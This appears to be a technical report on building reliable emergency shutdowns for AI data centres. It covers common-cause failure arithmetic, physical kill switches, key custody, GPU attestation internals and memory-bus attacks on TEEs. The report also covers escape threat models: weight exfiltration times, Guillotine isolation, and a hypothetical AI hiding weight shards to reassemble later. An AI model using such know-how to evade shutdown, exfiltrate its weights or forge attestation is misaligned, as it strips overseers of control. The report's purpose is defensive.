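Suppose that 10% of each mechanism's failures have a cause that also disables the other. Engineers call this fraction beta. Each mechanism fails in 1 of 100 emergencies, so shared causes disable both in 1 of 1,000. The remaining failures, 0.9 in 100 for each, coincide in 0.009 × 0.009, or about 1 in 12,000. Together, these give 0.00108, so the pair fails in about 1 of 925 emergencies. The backup is still worth having, but the pair is almost eleven times as likely to fail as it would be if all failures were independent.

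Adding more copies barely helps, because the same shared causes disable them too. A third shutdown of the same kind improves the failure rate only from 1 in 925 to 1 in 1,000. Halving the shared fraction to 5% improves it to about 1 in 1,700 with only two shutdowns.

The 10% used here is at the top of the range IEC 61508 gives for equipment such as sensors and valves (1% to 10%) and above its range for programmable electronics (0.5% to 5%), as reported in exida's *The Importance of Considering Common Cause with Redundant Systems*. Field records suggest higher figures. *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems* (Hauge, Hoem and colleagues, 2015) reviewed about 12,000 maintenance notifications from six Norwegian oil and gas installations and proposed values between 11% and 20%, depending on the equipment, where the industry's handbook had used 5% to 7%. For shutdown valves the figure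 rose from 5% to 12%, which would more than double the failure rate of the pair in this example.

Shared parts can be easy to overlook. Hauge and colleagues describe an installation where several emergency valves closed too slowly during a fire. The valves were separate, but they all drew hydraulic power from one unit. Workers had recently overhauled that unit, and air had probably remained in the lines.

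### Why an attacker is worse than bad luck

This arithmetic treats failures as accidents, but an attacker looks for whatever the two shutdowns have in common. If both accept the same administrator's password, and thieves hold it in 1 of 100 emergencies, they defeat both shutdowns in 1 of 100, the same as if there were no backup. The fraction of failures common to both has risen from 10% to 100%.

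An attacker can also start the emergency and block the shutdown at the same time, whereas hidden faults occur at random. Proof tests don't reveal a stolen password, because the shutdown still works during the test.

Counting the separate things an attacker must obtain to defeat both shutdowns is more useful than estimating the probability of this failure, which nobody can do reliably. Suppose anyone who has the administrator's password or controls the management network can defeat the main shutdown, and anyone who has the same password or can enter a locked room can defeat the backup. The password alone is then enough to defeat both. If the backup stops accepting passwords, the attacker must also enter the locked room, which neither a remote thief nor an AI system can do without a human accomplice.

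### What two shutdowns in a data centre might share

An AI data centre can easily have two shutdown mechanisms at every level without either being an independent backup for the other. The table gives a plausible pair for each level.

| Level | Main control and apparent backup | What they might share | A more independent backup |
|---|---|---|---|
| User account | Administration page; support team's suspension tool | Staff login, account database, the staff themselves | A block at the network gateway, with its own login |
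| Agent process | Job-management software; watchdog program on the same server | Operating system, network, any administrator rights the agent holds | A stop from a separate machine that the agent can't log into |
| Credentials | Revocation by the login system; automatic expiry | The login system and its signing key, which can issue new credentials | Blocks that outside services apply themselves |
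| Server | Command to the operating system; power-off through the management controller | Administrators' login, management network | A hand-operated switch on the rack's power supply |
| Chip | Firmware halt; refusal of a licence | The maker's firmware-signing key, the GPU's control processor | A power cut upstream of the chip |
| Building power | Building-management software; remotely operated breaker | Building network, facilities staff and their passwords | A hand-operated isolator that also cuts off batteries and generators |

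The server row is the easiest to misread. A baseboard management controller is a small computer on a server's main board that lets staff control the server remotely. According to CISA (2023), the American cybersecurity agency, it works separately from the operating system, even when the server is off. That makes it a useful second way to stop a server whose operating system no longer responds.

The baseboard management controller is also a valuable target, because one flaw can expose every server with the same firmware. NVIDIA's *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure* describes 18 vulnerabilities that the company's security researchers found in data-centre controller firmware, and nine working exploits they developed. Attackers have exploited another flaw, which let a remote attacker create an administrator account without a password on servers from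 makers including HPE, Lenovo and Asus, according to The Stack's *CVSS 10 bug in baseboard firmware exploited in the wild*. The American government added this flaw to its list of exploited vulnerabilities on 25 June 2025, according to NIST's *CVE-2024-54085*.

A separate management network makes such attacks harder. The US Department of Defense's *Performing Out-of-Band Network Management* (2020) recommends accepting management commands only from dedicated computers and having at least two of them in case one fails. But if the main shutdown and the backup both use that network, an intruder who reaches it can interfere with both.

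Accidents are also a reason for separation at the chip level. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (2025) uses two and a half years of error records from Delta, a large American AI supercomputer. It identifies the GPU System Processor, which runs much of the GPU's control software, as the GPU's most failure-prone hardware component. A firmware halt and a licence check that both ran on this processor would often fail together.

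### A backup made of switches and timers

A backup that avoids most of these links could be simple. An electrically held switch, or contactor, goes on the cable that feeds each group of AI servers, downstream of the batteries and generators so that they can't keep the servers running once the switch opens. A small timer circuit supplies the current that holds the switch closed.

Every 12 hours, two staff members enter a locked room and turn keys that reset the timer to 14 hours. If nobody comes, an alarm sounds for the last two hours before the timer runs out and the contactor opens. A button on the same panel cuts the current immediately. The panel has no network connection and no password, so software can neither renew the timer nor lock the staff out. Perez also argues for manual controls that people can use without credentials.

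The wire from the panel should run straight to the contactor. HSE warns that modern programmable motor controls can fail in ways that are hard to predict, and considers a direct connection normally practicable. The 2003 standard also offers a precedent for keeping AI out of the logic. For one class of general-purpose controller adapted to safety work, it requires assessors to confirm that the system does not use AI.

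The room needs its own electricity meter on the servers' power cables, so that staff can confirm that the servers have stopped without relying on the management software. The meter can't show what the servers are computing, so staff would need other evidence of danger before pressing the button, and an attacker might have falsified the usual monitoring data. A separate recorder on the outgoing network cables would provide a second source of evidence, although it couldn't read encrypted traffic.

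After a stop, the contactor stays open until people reset it. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, recommends requiring two people with physical authentication to restart large energy systems, and making it impossible to bypass the systems' emergency shutdown by cyber means alone. The same rule suits a data centre, where one person could stop the servers but deceiving or bribing one person wouldn't be enough to restart them.

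The timer covers cases in which the staff are absent, locked out or too confused to act. It doesn't cover cases in which staff renew it out of habit or because an attacker has persuaded them that nothing is wrong. It also doesn't stop the building's owner from running a cable round the contactor. Inspectors could seal the cables and check them, but stopping a determined owner would require a control inside the chips, such as a licence.

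*Guillotine* (Mickens, Radway and Netravali, 2025) proposes a more elaborate design for a model that might try to escape. The model runs on its own processor cores, while a separate set of cores can pause it, inspect it and power it down. No wires connect the model's cores to the memory of the other set. The design has six levels of isolation, with measures that include physically disconnecting the network cables and, at the extreme, flooding the data centre. If a regular "heartbeat" signal stops arriving, the system goes offline. The design would require new processors, whereas a contactor and a timer would work with existing ones.

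The voting rule that Mickens and colleagues propose would be useful in simpler designs. Any three of the seven administrators can tighten the isolation, but five must agree to relax it. If three want a stop, the other four are too few to reverse it. An attacker would have to win over five administrators to loosen the controls, or put five out of action to prevent a stop.

### Who holds the authorisation keys

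For chips that need licences, protecting the authorisation key matters as much as the locking mechanism, since a thief could use the key to keep every chip running, and destroying it can stop them all. Each extra copy makes the key harder to destroy but easier to steal.

Quorum signing eases this conflict. If three of five holders must sign, a thief needs three keys, and the system still works after two keys are lost. Any three holders can also stop the chips by refusing to sign. If all five had to sign, a thief would need all five keys, but one lost key or one refusal would stop the chips.

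The common-cause arithmetic also applies to key holders. Suppose each of three holders has a 1 in 100 chance of having a key stolen in a given year, and any two keys are enough to sign. If the thefts are independent, the chance that a thief gets at least two is about 1 in 3,400. If the holders all use the same model of HSM, and 10% of thefts exploit a flaw that exposes all three keys, the chance rises to about 1 in 800. Holders therefore need different equipment, staff and buildings, and preferably different employers.

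Petrie recommends encrypted backups in several regions and strict physical access controls. Giving each batch of chips its own key limits the damage from a theft only if the keys are stored in separate places, because a burglar who can take one key from a vault can probably take the others.

| Measure | What it achieves | What it costs in speed |
|---|---|---|
| HSM | A thief who takes over the connected computer can't copy the key | Little for each signature, but large volumes need many modules |
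| Quorum signing | One stolen or lost key is not enough | As long as the slowest necessary holder takes: seconds for machines, perhaps days for committees |
| Separate keys per batch | One theft exposes one batch | Little for each licence, but staff must repeat every backup and key change |
| Dispersed backups | One fire or raid can't destroy every copy | Recovery may take days of travel and identity checks |
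| Rotation | A stolen key becomes useless after a time | Every chip must learn the new key before the old one retires |

Key rotation is the hardest measure to combine with Petrie's embedded locks, because their public key is permanent. One solution would be to use the matching private key only to sign temporary keys, which would then sign the licences. The private key could stay in a vault. But a lock without a clock can't detect that a temporary key has expired, so it would also need write-once memory to record which keys to reject.

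The number of signatures creates a more awkward problem. In a calculation about nonces, Petrie assumes a million chips with 1,000 locks each and two licences per lock per day, which comes to two billion signatures a day, or about 23,000 a second. No committee could review each one. The holders would have to approve a list of chips and let machines sign for every chip on it. An attacker who could alter the list would get valid licences without stealing any key, so changes to the list need the same quorum as the key.

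### How long a licence should last

A chip in constant use with a seven-day licence can run for seven more days if the authoriser withdraws permission just after the chip receives the licence. It can also run for up to seven days if the network fails. The delay in stopping the chip always equals the outage it can survive, because the chip can't distinguish a refusal from a broken cable and can run in either case until its licence expires.

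An owner who renews a licence only at the last moment might have an hour left on it when the network fails. Topping it up to seven days every day would keep at least six days remaining, but a withdrawal would then always take at least six days to stop a busy chip.

Licences that count work instead of time, as in Petrie's designs, limit how much computing the owner can do after permission ends, but not when the chip stops. A chip that runs for a tenth of the time would take 70 days to use up a seven-day allowance.

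Daily licences would reduce the shutdown delay to a day, but any outage longer than a day would stop lawful users, including an outage at the authoriser's own offices. Slow key recovery also limits how short licences can be. If recovering a key from a distant vault takes four days, chips need more than four days left on their licences when recovery begins, or they will all stop before the key arrives.

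No licence length gives both a quick stop and tolerance of long outages. It is better to let licences run for days and cut the power in an emergency. On chips with Petrie's embedded locks, cutting the power also cancels the remaining allowance.

### Missed stops and wrongful stops

Any shutdown mechanism can fail to trigger when needed or trigger unnecessarily. Perez illustrates both failures with escalators. In February 2026, a man was caught at the bottom of an escalator at a station near Boston, and riders passed him for more than twenty minutes before an employee stopped it. He died ten days later. Pressing the stop button without cause can also injure riders.

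Designers can trade one error for the other by changing how many channels must agree before a stop. Suppose each channel misses 1 in 100 emergencies and stops the servers wrongly once in ten years, and that 10% of each kind of error affects all channels at once:

| Rule for stopping | Emergencies missed | Wrongful stops |
|---|---|---|
| One channel alone | 1 in 100 | Every 10 years |
| Either of two | 1 in 925 | About every 5 years |
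| Both of two | 1 in 53 | About every 100 years |
| Any two of three | About 1 in 800 | About every 100 years |

Requiring two of three channels to trigger a stop is the best compromise here, and HSE gives two of three as an example for sensors. It misses slightly more emergencies than requiring either of two, but causes about a twentieth as many wrongful stops. If both of two are required, an attacker can prevent a stop by defeating only one channel.

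Human error changes these figures. HSE says that designers typically assume an operator will fail to take the correct action in 1 of 10 cases, and that 1 in 100 may be achievable with exceptional care. Under the typical assumption, a backup that depends on someone pressing a button would fail one time in ten even with an excellent contactor. A timer that stops the servers when nobody acts avoids some of that error but causes more wrongful stops.

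Someone also has to decide how much evidence justifies a stop. If stopping costs $2 million and would prevent $500 million of damage from a real danger, it is worthwhile when the chance that the danger is real exceeds 2/500, or 0.4%. If stopping would cost $250 million because hospitals depend on the system, the threshold rises to 50%. Gruetzemacher applies similar reasoning to whole societies and concludes that food reserves and spare power supplies would make leaders more willing to order a drastic shutdown, because the shutdown would do less harm.

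### When stopping is dangerous

A shutdown that only removes power needs little else to work. HSE contrasts this with protection that must keep something running, such as emergency cooling, and so depends on its own supplies of power and water. A data centre may need both kinds. The contactor should cut power to the AI servers but leave the pumps, fire alarms and door locks running on another circuit.

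A backup shutdown should also leave other people's computers running. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes that unplugging a whole data centre would harm any important non-AI work inside, and recommends keeping that work separate from AI work. Shutdowns that are safe individually can be dangerous together, and IEC requires designers to consider this possibility. For example, a grid operator might easily cope with one large data centre disconnecting, but not with ten disconnecting within a second.

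The greater danger is to people who depend on the AI system. If it is shut down while driving a car or assigning hospital beds, something else has to take over. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), a research agenda, lists this handover as one reason off-switches are difficult to build. A hospital could keep a simpler scheduling program ready and have staff practise with it every month.

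*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) proposes a strict rule for such cases, under which developers must not create any dependency that prevents an emergency shutdown. If one appears anyway, they must restore the ability to shut down the AI system before it continues any work that affects safety. This is sensible, but it would exclude some profitable uses, since a hospital that had dismissed its schedulers couldn't keep using the system until it had replaced them.

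Throttling is safer than stopping when the danger comes from speed or scale. If trading programs are reacting to one another faster than people can follow, limiting each to one order a minute gives staff time to investigate without abandoning every open trade. Gruetzemacher recommends automatic circuit breakers of this kind, which reset quickly, for accidental losses of control. The breakers should disconnect the system if they are compromised.

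Blocking the outputs of an AI system that is working against its operators is better than throttling it, because a slow system can still send a harmful command. The third level in Guillotine cuts off all the model's inputs and outputs but leaves its processors powered, so that investigators can examine evidence in its memory that a power cut would erase. Blocking relies on more complicated equipment than a contactor, so the power cut should remain available if the block fails.

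### What a shutdown cannot reach

Switching off a data centre doesn't affect copies of the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) stored elsewhere. A model with a trillion one-byte weights takes up a terabyte, which a thief or the model itself could send out in about 13 minutes over a connection of 10 billion bits a second. A 14-hour timer would be far too slow to prevent that, and a shutdown button might be too if nobody noticed the transfer. A hardware limit of 100 million bits a second on outgoing traffic would lengthen the copying to 22 hours, but it would also restrict how many customers the data centre could serve.

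Once a copy is running elsewhere, someone has to find it. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* suggests that watermarks and tools for detecting AI-written text might help trace a rogue system to its hardware. These tools would be less useful against a copy that produced no text that outsiders could see. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) adds that stopping the original system may not stop a wider process, because other people and systems may already have acted on its outputs.

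Copies also make ending a shutdown risky. Gruetzemacher describes a hypothetical AI system that hides pieces of its weights on thousands of household devices, along with a small program that monitors the news. When reports suggest that authorities are relaxing restrictions, the program reassembles the model. No such case is known, and running a large model across household devices would be very slow. Still, the example is a reason to search for copies before restoring power and networks, and to restart machines in a restricted mode while the search continues.

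## Inspection of the keys and security processors in Nvidia GPUs

A lock inside a GPU would depend on the maker's keys and firmware, unlike external switches, timers and meters, which work regardless of what is inside the chip. Nvidia's H100 already has signed firmware, a secret key unique to each chip and several small security processors. Nvidia uses them for its confidential computing mode, which runs a customer's work inside a trusted execution environment (TEE).

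Much of what outsiders know about these parts comes from a study by Gu and colleagues at IBM Research and Ohio State University. They released a first version in 2025 and presented a later one at the machine-learning conference MLSys in 2026.

### How researchers examined a closed design

Nvidia publishes the source code of the GPU's kernel driver, through which the operating system controls the chip. It doesn't publish the code of the firmware or of important parts of CUDA, which applications use to run work on the GPU. Gu and colleagues therefore added code to the open driver to record the messages it exchanged with an H100. They labelled the messages with the names of 1,588 commands from Nvidia's development kit.

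To study the closed part of CUDA, they replaced a public encryption library it relies on with their own version and saw which keys it was using. They also wrote small test programs, including one that caused memory errors on purpose, and compared the results with Nvidia's patents, forum posts and a conference talk.

In one experiment, Gu and colleagues measured how much of the H100 remains visible to the host, the machine's own operating software. They read all 4.2 million positions in the chip's main window of control registers, once in ordinary mode and once in confidential mode. In ordinary mode, about 8% returned a value other than zero or an error code. In confidential mode, only 1,042 (0.02%) did, because a firewall hid the rest. Nvidia hasn't documented most of these registers, so the researchers couldn't tell what the 1,042 do or whether exposing them is dangerous.

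### Start-up

When an H100 starts, each component checks the next one's firmware before letting it run:

1. On some boards, a separate controller made by Microchip checks the firmware of the Foundation Security Processor, a small processor on the GPU. Permanent start-up code on the GPU checks the same firmware.
2. The driver tells the Foundation Security Processor where to find the first piece of firmware for the GPU System Processor, which manages the chip. The Foundation Security Processor verifies the signature and launches it.
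3. That first piece fetches, verifies and loads the rest of the GPU System Processor's firmware.
4. The GPU System Processor verifies and starts the Secure Processor, which checks and decrypts incoming data and erases memory after use.

The GPU System Processor's firmware comes with the driver, so Nvidia can replace it without changing the chip. The firmware licence check that Petrie proposed could also come with the driver. The fourth step is the least certain because it happens entirely inside the GPU. Gu and colleagues assume it involves another signature check, but don't know how Nvidia installs or updates the Secure Processor's firmware.

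*FAARM* (2025) describes an attack on Arm's Mali GPUs that is possible without such checks. Someone who controls the operating system loads altered firmware into the GPU's management processor and so bypasses the memory protection that several TEE designs rely on. Those designs protected the memory but did not verify the firmware. The proposed fix is to check the firmware's signature before any protected work begins. Nvidia's GPUs already do this, and the company says firmware authentication began with the V100, two data-centre generations before the H100.

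### Agreeing on secret keys

The CPU and GPU communicate through hardware that an attacker might tap, so they need a shared secret to encrypt their traffic. They create one by Diffie–Hellman key exchange, according to Nvidia's white paper *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025).

In a simplified example, the CPU and GPU both know the numbers 23 and 5. The CPU secretly picks 7, raises 5 to the seventh power, divides by 23 and sends the remainder, 17. The GPU secretly picks 3, does the same and sends 10. The CPU then raises 10 to the seventh power, the GPU raises 17 to the third, and both get a remainder of 14 after dividing by 23. An eavesdropper sees 17 and 10 but neither secret. They could easily find the secrets here by trying every possibility, but real exchanges use numbers large enough to make that impractical.

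The driver and the GPU derive working keys from the shared secret. Gu and colleagues list 44 keys, with six for the GPU System Processor, six for the Secure Processor and 32 for the engines that copy data. The keys differ by direction of traffic and by privilege level. Each side also counts messages, which prevents replay. The keys disappear when the customer's virtual machine ends or the GPU resets.

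### How a GPU proves what it is

Nvidia burns a device identity key into fuses in each H100 during manufacture. This key helps prove that a genuine Nvidia GPU is at the other end of a connection, which a key exchange alone can't do. At start-up, the chip derives a second key, the attestation key, from digests of its first management firmware and certain security fuses. The chip uses the attestation key to sign reports about its condition.

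A verifier trusts the attestation key because of a chain of five certificates, each a signed statement about who holds a public key. The device identity key signs the attestation certificate, and Nvidia's provisioning authority signs the device identity certificate. Nvidia's provisioner, model and root certificates are above these in the chain. The verifier uses its own copy of the root certificate, because a compromised driver could supply a false one, and queries an Nvidia service to check whether the company has revoked any of the other certificates.

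The verifier then requests the signed report, which contains 64 measurements, mostly digests of firmware and settings. It downloads Nvidia's signed list of expected values and checks each measurement against it. If everything matches, the verifier has good evidence that the device is a genuine GPU running approved firmware with the right security settings. Nvidia's *GPU Claims* presents the result as true-or-false statements, including a warning for when Nvidia has put a certificate on hold.

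The report doesn't identify the AI model on the GPU or the purpose of the work. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) points out that the report also doesn't show where the machine is.

A genuine, untampered GPU can also fail the comparison. Nvidia repairs some Hopper GPUs (the generation that includes the H100) by permanently switching off faulty memory channels, which changes the chip's measurements. Nvidia warned that the repaired chips could fail attestation with certain driver versions. If a shutdown system shut down GPUs after every failed report, a routine repair could have triggered it.

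### Whose keys the system relies on

Customers can run the verifier themselves or use an outside service. Yeluri, Yoon and colleagues, from Intel and Nvidia, describe how Nvidia's service checks a report and returns a signed verdict. Intel (2026) offers another that assesses the CPU's TEE and the GPU together. Either arrangement depends on several keys:

| Key or service | What it vouches for | What a thief could do with it |
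|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's firmware-signing key | Firmware that the chip may run | Get altered firmware past the start-up checks |
| Nvidia's root and provisioning keys | Each GPU's identity | Pass off a fake device as a genuine GPU |
| Nvidia's key for reference measurements | The list of expected values | Add altered firmware to the list |
| Nvidia's revocation service | Which certificates are still valid | Make a withdrawn certificate look valid |
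| One GPU's attestation key | That chip's condition | Sign a clean report whatever the chip is running |
| Intel's or AMD's CPU attestation keys | The protected virtual machine | Pass off an exposed machine as a protected one |
| Nvidia's or Intel's verification service | The final verdict | Issue a pass without any GPU |

Nvidia controls most of these keys, though each gives some protection if another is stolen. Altered firmware signed with a stolen key might start successfully but still fail attestation, because its digest wouldn't be on the list of expected values. A thief who also had the key for reference measurements could add the digest to that list. The protection therefore depends on whether Nvidia keeps the two keys in separate places under separate staff, which outsiders can't see.

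An independent verifier would reduce reliance on Nvidia's own verification, but it would still need Nvidia's certificates to identify the chip and Nvidia's reference values to check the firmware.

### Weaknesses in the traffic between CPU and GPU

The weaknesses that Gu and colleagues found are in the traffic between the CPU and the GPU, which passes through memory that the host can read. They did not extract a key from the GPU or make it run unsigned firmware.

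The driver encrypts the commands it sends to the GPU System Processor but leaves the queue's addresses, headers and position markers unencrypted. A hostile host can use these to guess what kind of command is being sent. It might also be able to change the markers so that the GPU skips, repeats or reorders commands. The host could interfere in the same way with a stop order sent through this queue.

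Signals from the Secure Processor to the driver are unprotected, apparently because the processor can decrypt but not encrypt. They include confirmations that it has erased a block of memory. A host that altered these signals could mislead the driver about whether the work was finished, but it couldn't change the signed commands.

An observer could also estimate the size of a transfer from how long it takes, without decrypting it. Among 4,394 recorded transfers, those of 4,096 bytes took noticeably longer than those of 256 bytes or fewer. Gu and colleagues recommend making all such operations take the same time or adding random delays.

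The two versions of the study differ on how serious it is that part of the Secure Processor's command queue is neither encrypted nor signed. In 2025, Gu and colleagues thought that tampering with the queue would only deny service, which Nvidia's design doesn't try to prevent. In the later version, they write that it also reveals information and partly undermines the integrity of the GPU's work. They reported all their findings to Nvidia's security response team but don't describe a reply. Some of the design has since improved. Earlier drivers used the same signing key for ordinary commands and for erasing memory, while newer ones use separate keys.

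### Why confidential mode is not a shutdown mechanism

Confidential mode doesn't guarantee availability, so a regulator can't rely on it to deliver a stop order. Nertney and Mandakolathur give disconnecting the GPU's power as an example of an attack that the mode doesn't address.

According to NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*, attestation typically happens once, when a workload starts. It therefore does not act as a dead man's switch. If Nvidia revoked a GPU's certificate an hour later, the next verifier to check the certificate would detect the revocation, but nothing in the published process would stop the work already running.

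In confidential mode, the GPU accepts work only after its "ready" flag is set. NVIDIA warns that if anyone clears the flag after attestation, the driver fails to load until someone resets the virtual machine. Although this resembles an off-switch, the customer's own software checks the attestation report, and the customer decides whether to mark the GPU ready. The arrangement protects the customer from the cloud company. An owner could avoid the check by running the GPU in ordinary mode.

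Attestation is more useful for preventing a restart. A developer can store its model in encrypted form and release the decryption key only to machines that pass attestation. If the operator cuts the power, the GPU loses its session keys and the model in its memory. The machine must pass attestation again to get the model back, and the developer can refuse to release the key. This works only while nobody else has an unencrypted copy.

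The GPU's protection also depends on the CPU's security. Confidential mode requires an Intel or AMD processor with its own TEE, because the driver inside the protected virtual machine negotiates the secret and holds the working keys. An attacker who could read that virtual machine's memory could take those keys without attacking the GPU. An attacker could also forge CPU reports using stolen CPU attestation keys, which researchers have extracted in the laboratory.

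Confidential mode also prevents a data-centre operator from examining what a suspicious AI system is doing. It disables the GPU's performance counters and blocks debugging connections, since an attacker could use either to learn about the workload. The operator can still measure power and network traffic, but more detailed monitoring has to run inside the TEE with the customer's agreement.

### What changed with Blackwell

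Blackwell, the generation after Hopper, kept the same attestation procedure for single GPUs, according to NVIDIA's *Blackwell Single GPU Attestation Example*. Protection for groups of GPUs changed more. On Hopper, a protected group had to include all eight GPUs in a server, and NVLink traffic between them was unencrypted. Blackwell encrypts that traffic and allows smaller groups.

Yin and Wang (2026), in *The Serialized Bridge*, tested this on a server with eight B300s, a later Blackwell model. Two customers could use separate pairs of GPUs at the same time, each seeing only its own. However, customers couldn't verify the software that divides up the GPUs or the routing tables in the switches that connect them. The host controls both, so customers have to trust its operator for this part of the system, even though confidential computing is supposed to make that unnecessary.

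Published accounts disagree about whether Blackwell encrypts the GPU's own memory. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) lists memory encryption among Blackwell's improvements over the H100, which doesn't encrypt its memory. Yin and Wang say that a firewall protects the memory without encryption, citing Gu and colleagues, who studied the H100. Yin and Wang's B300 ran at almost full speed on work that stayed inside the GPU. This is consistent with unencrypted memory, but dedicated circuits can also encrypt memory with little loss of speed. Encryption would matter most if an attacker might open the chip package, a threat the H100 isn't designed to resist.

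Nvidia also plans to replace the shared staging memory between CPU and GPU with a direct encrypted connection. Blackwell's hardware is meant to support this, but the software has lagged. Linux gained initial support for the necessary link encryption in February 2026. In June, *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) reported that the full feature was not yet shipping on the systems tested.

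NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* describes Rubin, the following generation, as the third with confidential computing. It also advertises a version for "bare metal" servers, aimed at developers who want to run frontier models on other companies' infrastructure.

### The cost in speed

Operators are more likely to leave confidential mode on if it costs little. Three sets of measurements on Blackwell give very different figures:

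| Test | Loss of speed in confidential mode |
|---|---|
| NVIDIA: B300, one large model at 14 combinations of load and input length | 1.0–7.5% |
| Asad and Grunseid: B200, tuned software, four or eight GPUs answering requests | About 1.5–3% |
| Asad and Grunseid: one B200, standard software | 34–39% |
| Asad and Grunseid: eight B200s, training | About 10–13%, or 24% in one low-precision test |
| Yin and Wang: one B300, four models generating text | 13–28% |

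The GPU's arithmetic hardly slows down. Yin and Wang measured large matrix multiplications at 99.8% of normal speed. The delays come from communication between the CPU and the GPU, and between GPUs.

Asad and Grunseid traced much of the slowdown on a single GPU to a fixed delay of about 12 microseconds each time the CPU submits work. In one test, producing the next token for a batch of requests took about 185 submissions. At 12 microseconds each, that adds 2.2 milliseconds, close to the measured increase from 4.51 to 6.79 milliseconds. Bundling submissions removes most of the delay.

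Confidential mode also slows software that tries to copy results while the GPU computes the next step, because the copying blocks other work. When Yin and Wang turned off the relevant scheduling option, the performance loss in one test fell from 21% to 9%.

All three groups work for companies with a commercial interest in confidential computing, and most of Yin and Wang's B300 figures come from single runs. Still, they agree that software explains much of the difference. Encrypted traffic between GPUs is harder to avoid, so confidential computing slows training more than it slows most well-configured uses of a finished model.

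Restarting can also be slow. Loading a 120-billion-parameter model onto a B300 GPU in confidential computing mode took 287 seconds with the standard loader. Yin and Wang cut the time to 8.4 seconds with software designed for the encrypted connection. An operator who can restore service that quickly has less reason to hesitate before a precautionary stop.

### What inspection cannot reveal

Attestation can show that a GPU is running the firmware Nvidia approved, but not what that firmware does. If Nvidia has signed harmful firmware, its digest will match the reference value just as reliably as that of harmless firmware.

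Even basic facts about the H100 remain uncertain, including which processor creates the attestation report. Nvidia names the Secure Processor in its patents but the Foundation Security Processor in a presentation. Gu and colleagues couldn't determine which account is right, but they consider the difference unimportant to users because both processors are trusted parts of the system. However, anyone adding a licence check would need to know which processor controls the keys and what else runs on it.

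External testing is particularly poor at ruling out hidden functions. If the firmware disabled the chip on receiving one secret 128-bit number, a tester trying a trillion numbers a second would need around ten billion billion years to try them all. Nvidia has denied building kill switches into its chips. Nothing in Gu and colleagues' study contradicts this, but their methods could not have confirmed it. Confirming it would require access to the firmware's source code, a way to check that the code matches what the chip runs, and an examination of the silicon.

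An open root of trust would make part of this inspection possible. AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia introduced an open-source design called Caliptra in 2022 so that outsiders could inspect the circuits and firmware that perform a chip's first security checks. The root of trust in Nvidia's H100, released the same year, relies on Nvidia's own processor and, on some boards, Microchip's controller. It is unclear whether any AI accelerator now on sale contains Caliptra, and a company can support the project without using the design in its GPUs.

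Caliptra would also leave most of the firmware closed. For example, it could verify a signature on the GPU System Processor's code without making that code public. Buyers would still have to confirm that the factory had built the published design and added nothing to it. Whoever held the firmware-signing key could also still approve a harmful update.

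## Laboratory attacks on attestation, GPU memory and remote power control

Researchers have extracted keys from the Intel and AMD processors that the H100 relies on in confidential mode, though Gu and colleagues did not extract one from the H100 itself. Researchers have also used ordinary GPU programs to take control of the host computer, which could endanger the controllers that switch servers off remotely. Most of the key extractions require someone to open the server, while the GPU attacks require only permission to run a program.

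### How encrypted memory leaks

A server processor with a TEE encrypts protected data before sending it to main memory. The data travels to plug-in memory modules over a set of wires called the memory bus. Someone with a probe on the bus sees only the encrypted data, called ciphertext.

Ciphertext still leaks information if the same data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext. Suppose a program stores a yes-or-no answer at one address, and "yes" always crosses the memory bus as 7F3A and "no" as C218. An observer who can't decrypt either value can still see when the answer changes. Once the observer learns which value means "yes", they can read every later answer. Intel's and AMD's server processors have this weakness. *TEE Anchor* (2026), a paper on defending TEEs against physical attacks, explains that their encryption varies with the memory address but not with time.

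*TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues) used this weakness to copy attestation keys. The attack was made public in October 2025 and presented as a poster at the 2026 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy. When the processor signs a report, it takes a secret random number a few bits at a time and looks up each piece in a table in memory. If the pieces are four bits long, the table has 16 entries. An observer who knows what each entry looks like in encrypted form can tell which one the processor fetched, and learns four bits of the secret number. After 64 lookups, the observer has all 256 bits and can calculate the signing key from the number and that single signature.

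The attacker needs physical access to the machine and full control of its operating system. They insert a small circuit board called an interposer between a memory module and its socket, and record the signals with a logic analyser. Earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000, but Chuang and colleagues spent less than $1,000, using second-hand parts, tweezers and a soldering iron.

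That price excludes a good deal of skilled work. The analyser could monitor only one of the server's 16 memory channels, so the researchers had to work out how Intel distributes data among them and then alter the operating system to place the data they wanted on the monitored channel. Anyone repeating the attack could skip much of that research.

The Intel machine was fully updated, and Intel's attestation system rated it "UpToDate". With the machine's key, Chuang and colleagues could sign a report identifying any computer as a protected Intel machine. They then passed Nvidia's GPU attestation while running a programming notebook and a language-model service without TEE protection. Nvidia's certificate chain did not stop them because they presented a genuine report from a GPU in another computer. Normally, trusted software in the CPU's protected virtual machine connects the GPU's report to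 the GPU it is using. If the CPU report is forged, there is no assurance that this software is running.

The same equipment also recovered signing keys from inside a protected virtual machine on AMD's Zen 5 processors. AMD had added a feature that hides ciphertext from the host's software, but it doesn't hide what crosses the bus.

Two earlier attacks, WireTap and Battering RAM, used interposers on older DDR4 memory and depend on the same predictable encryption. WireTap, by some of the same researchers, passively records ciphertext and matches it to known values, as the newer attack does. Battering RAM's interposer actively makes two addresses lead to the same physical location, so an attacker can reach protected data through an address that should lead elsewhere. According to Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025), both were specific to its third-generation Xeon servers, while the newer attack extends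 to the fourth and fifth generations and to Xeon 6, all of which use DDR5.

### Are physical attacks out of scope?

Intel and AMD replied that they don't guarantee that their TEEs resist physical attacks of this kind. AMD plans no mitigation, according to its *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025).

This is a reasonable answer for a hospital that rents a server from a large cloud company. A thief would have to enter a guarded building, find the right machine, open it and control its operating system. The hospital relies on the company's guards and locks for physical security and on the TEE for protection against hostile software.

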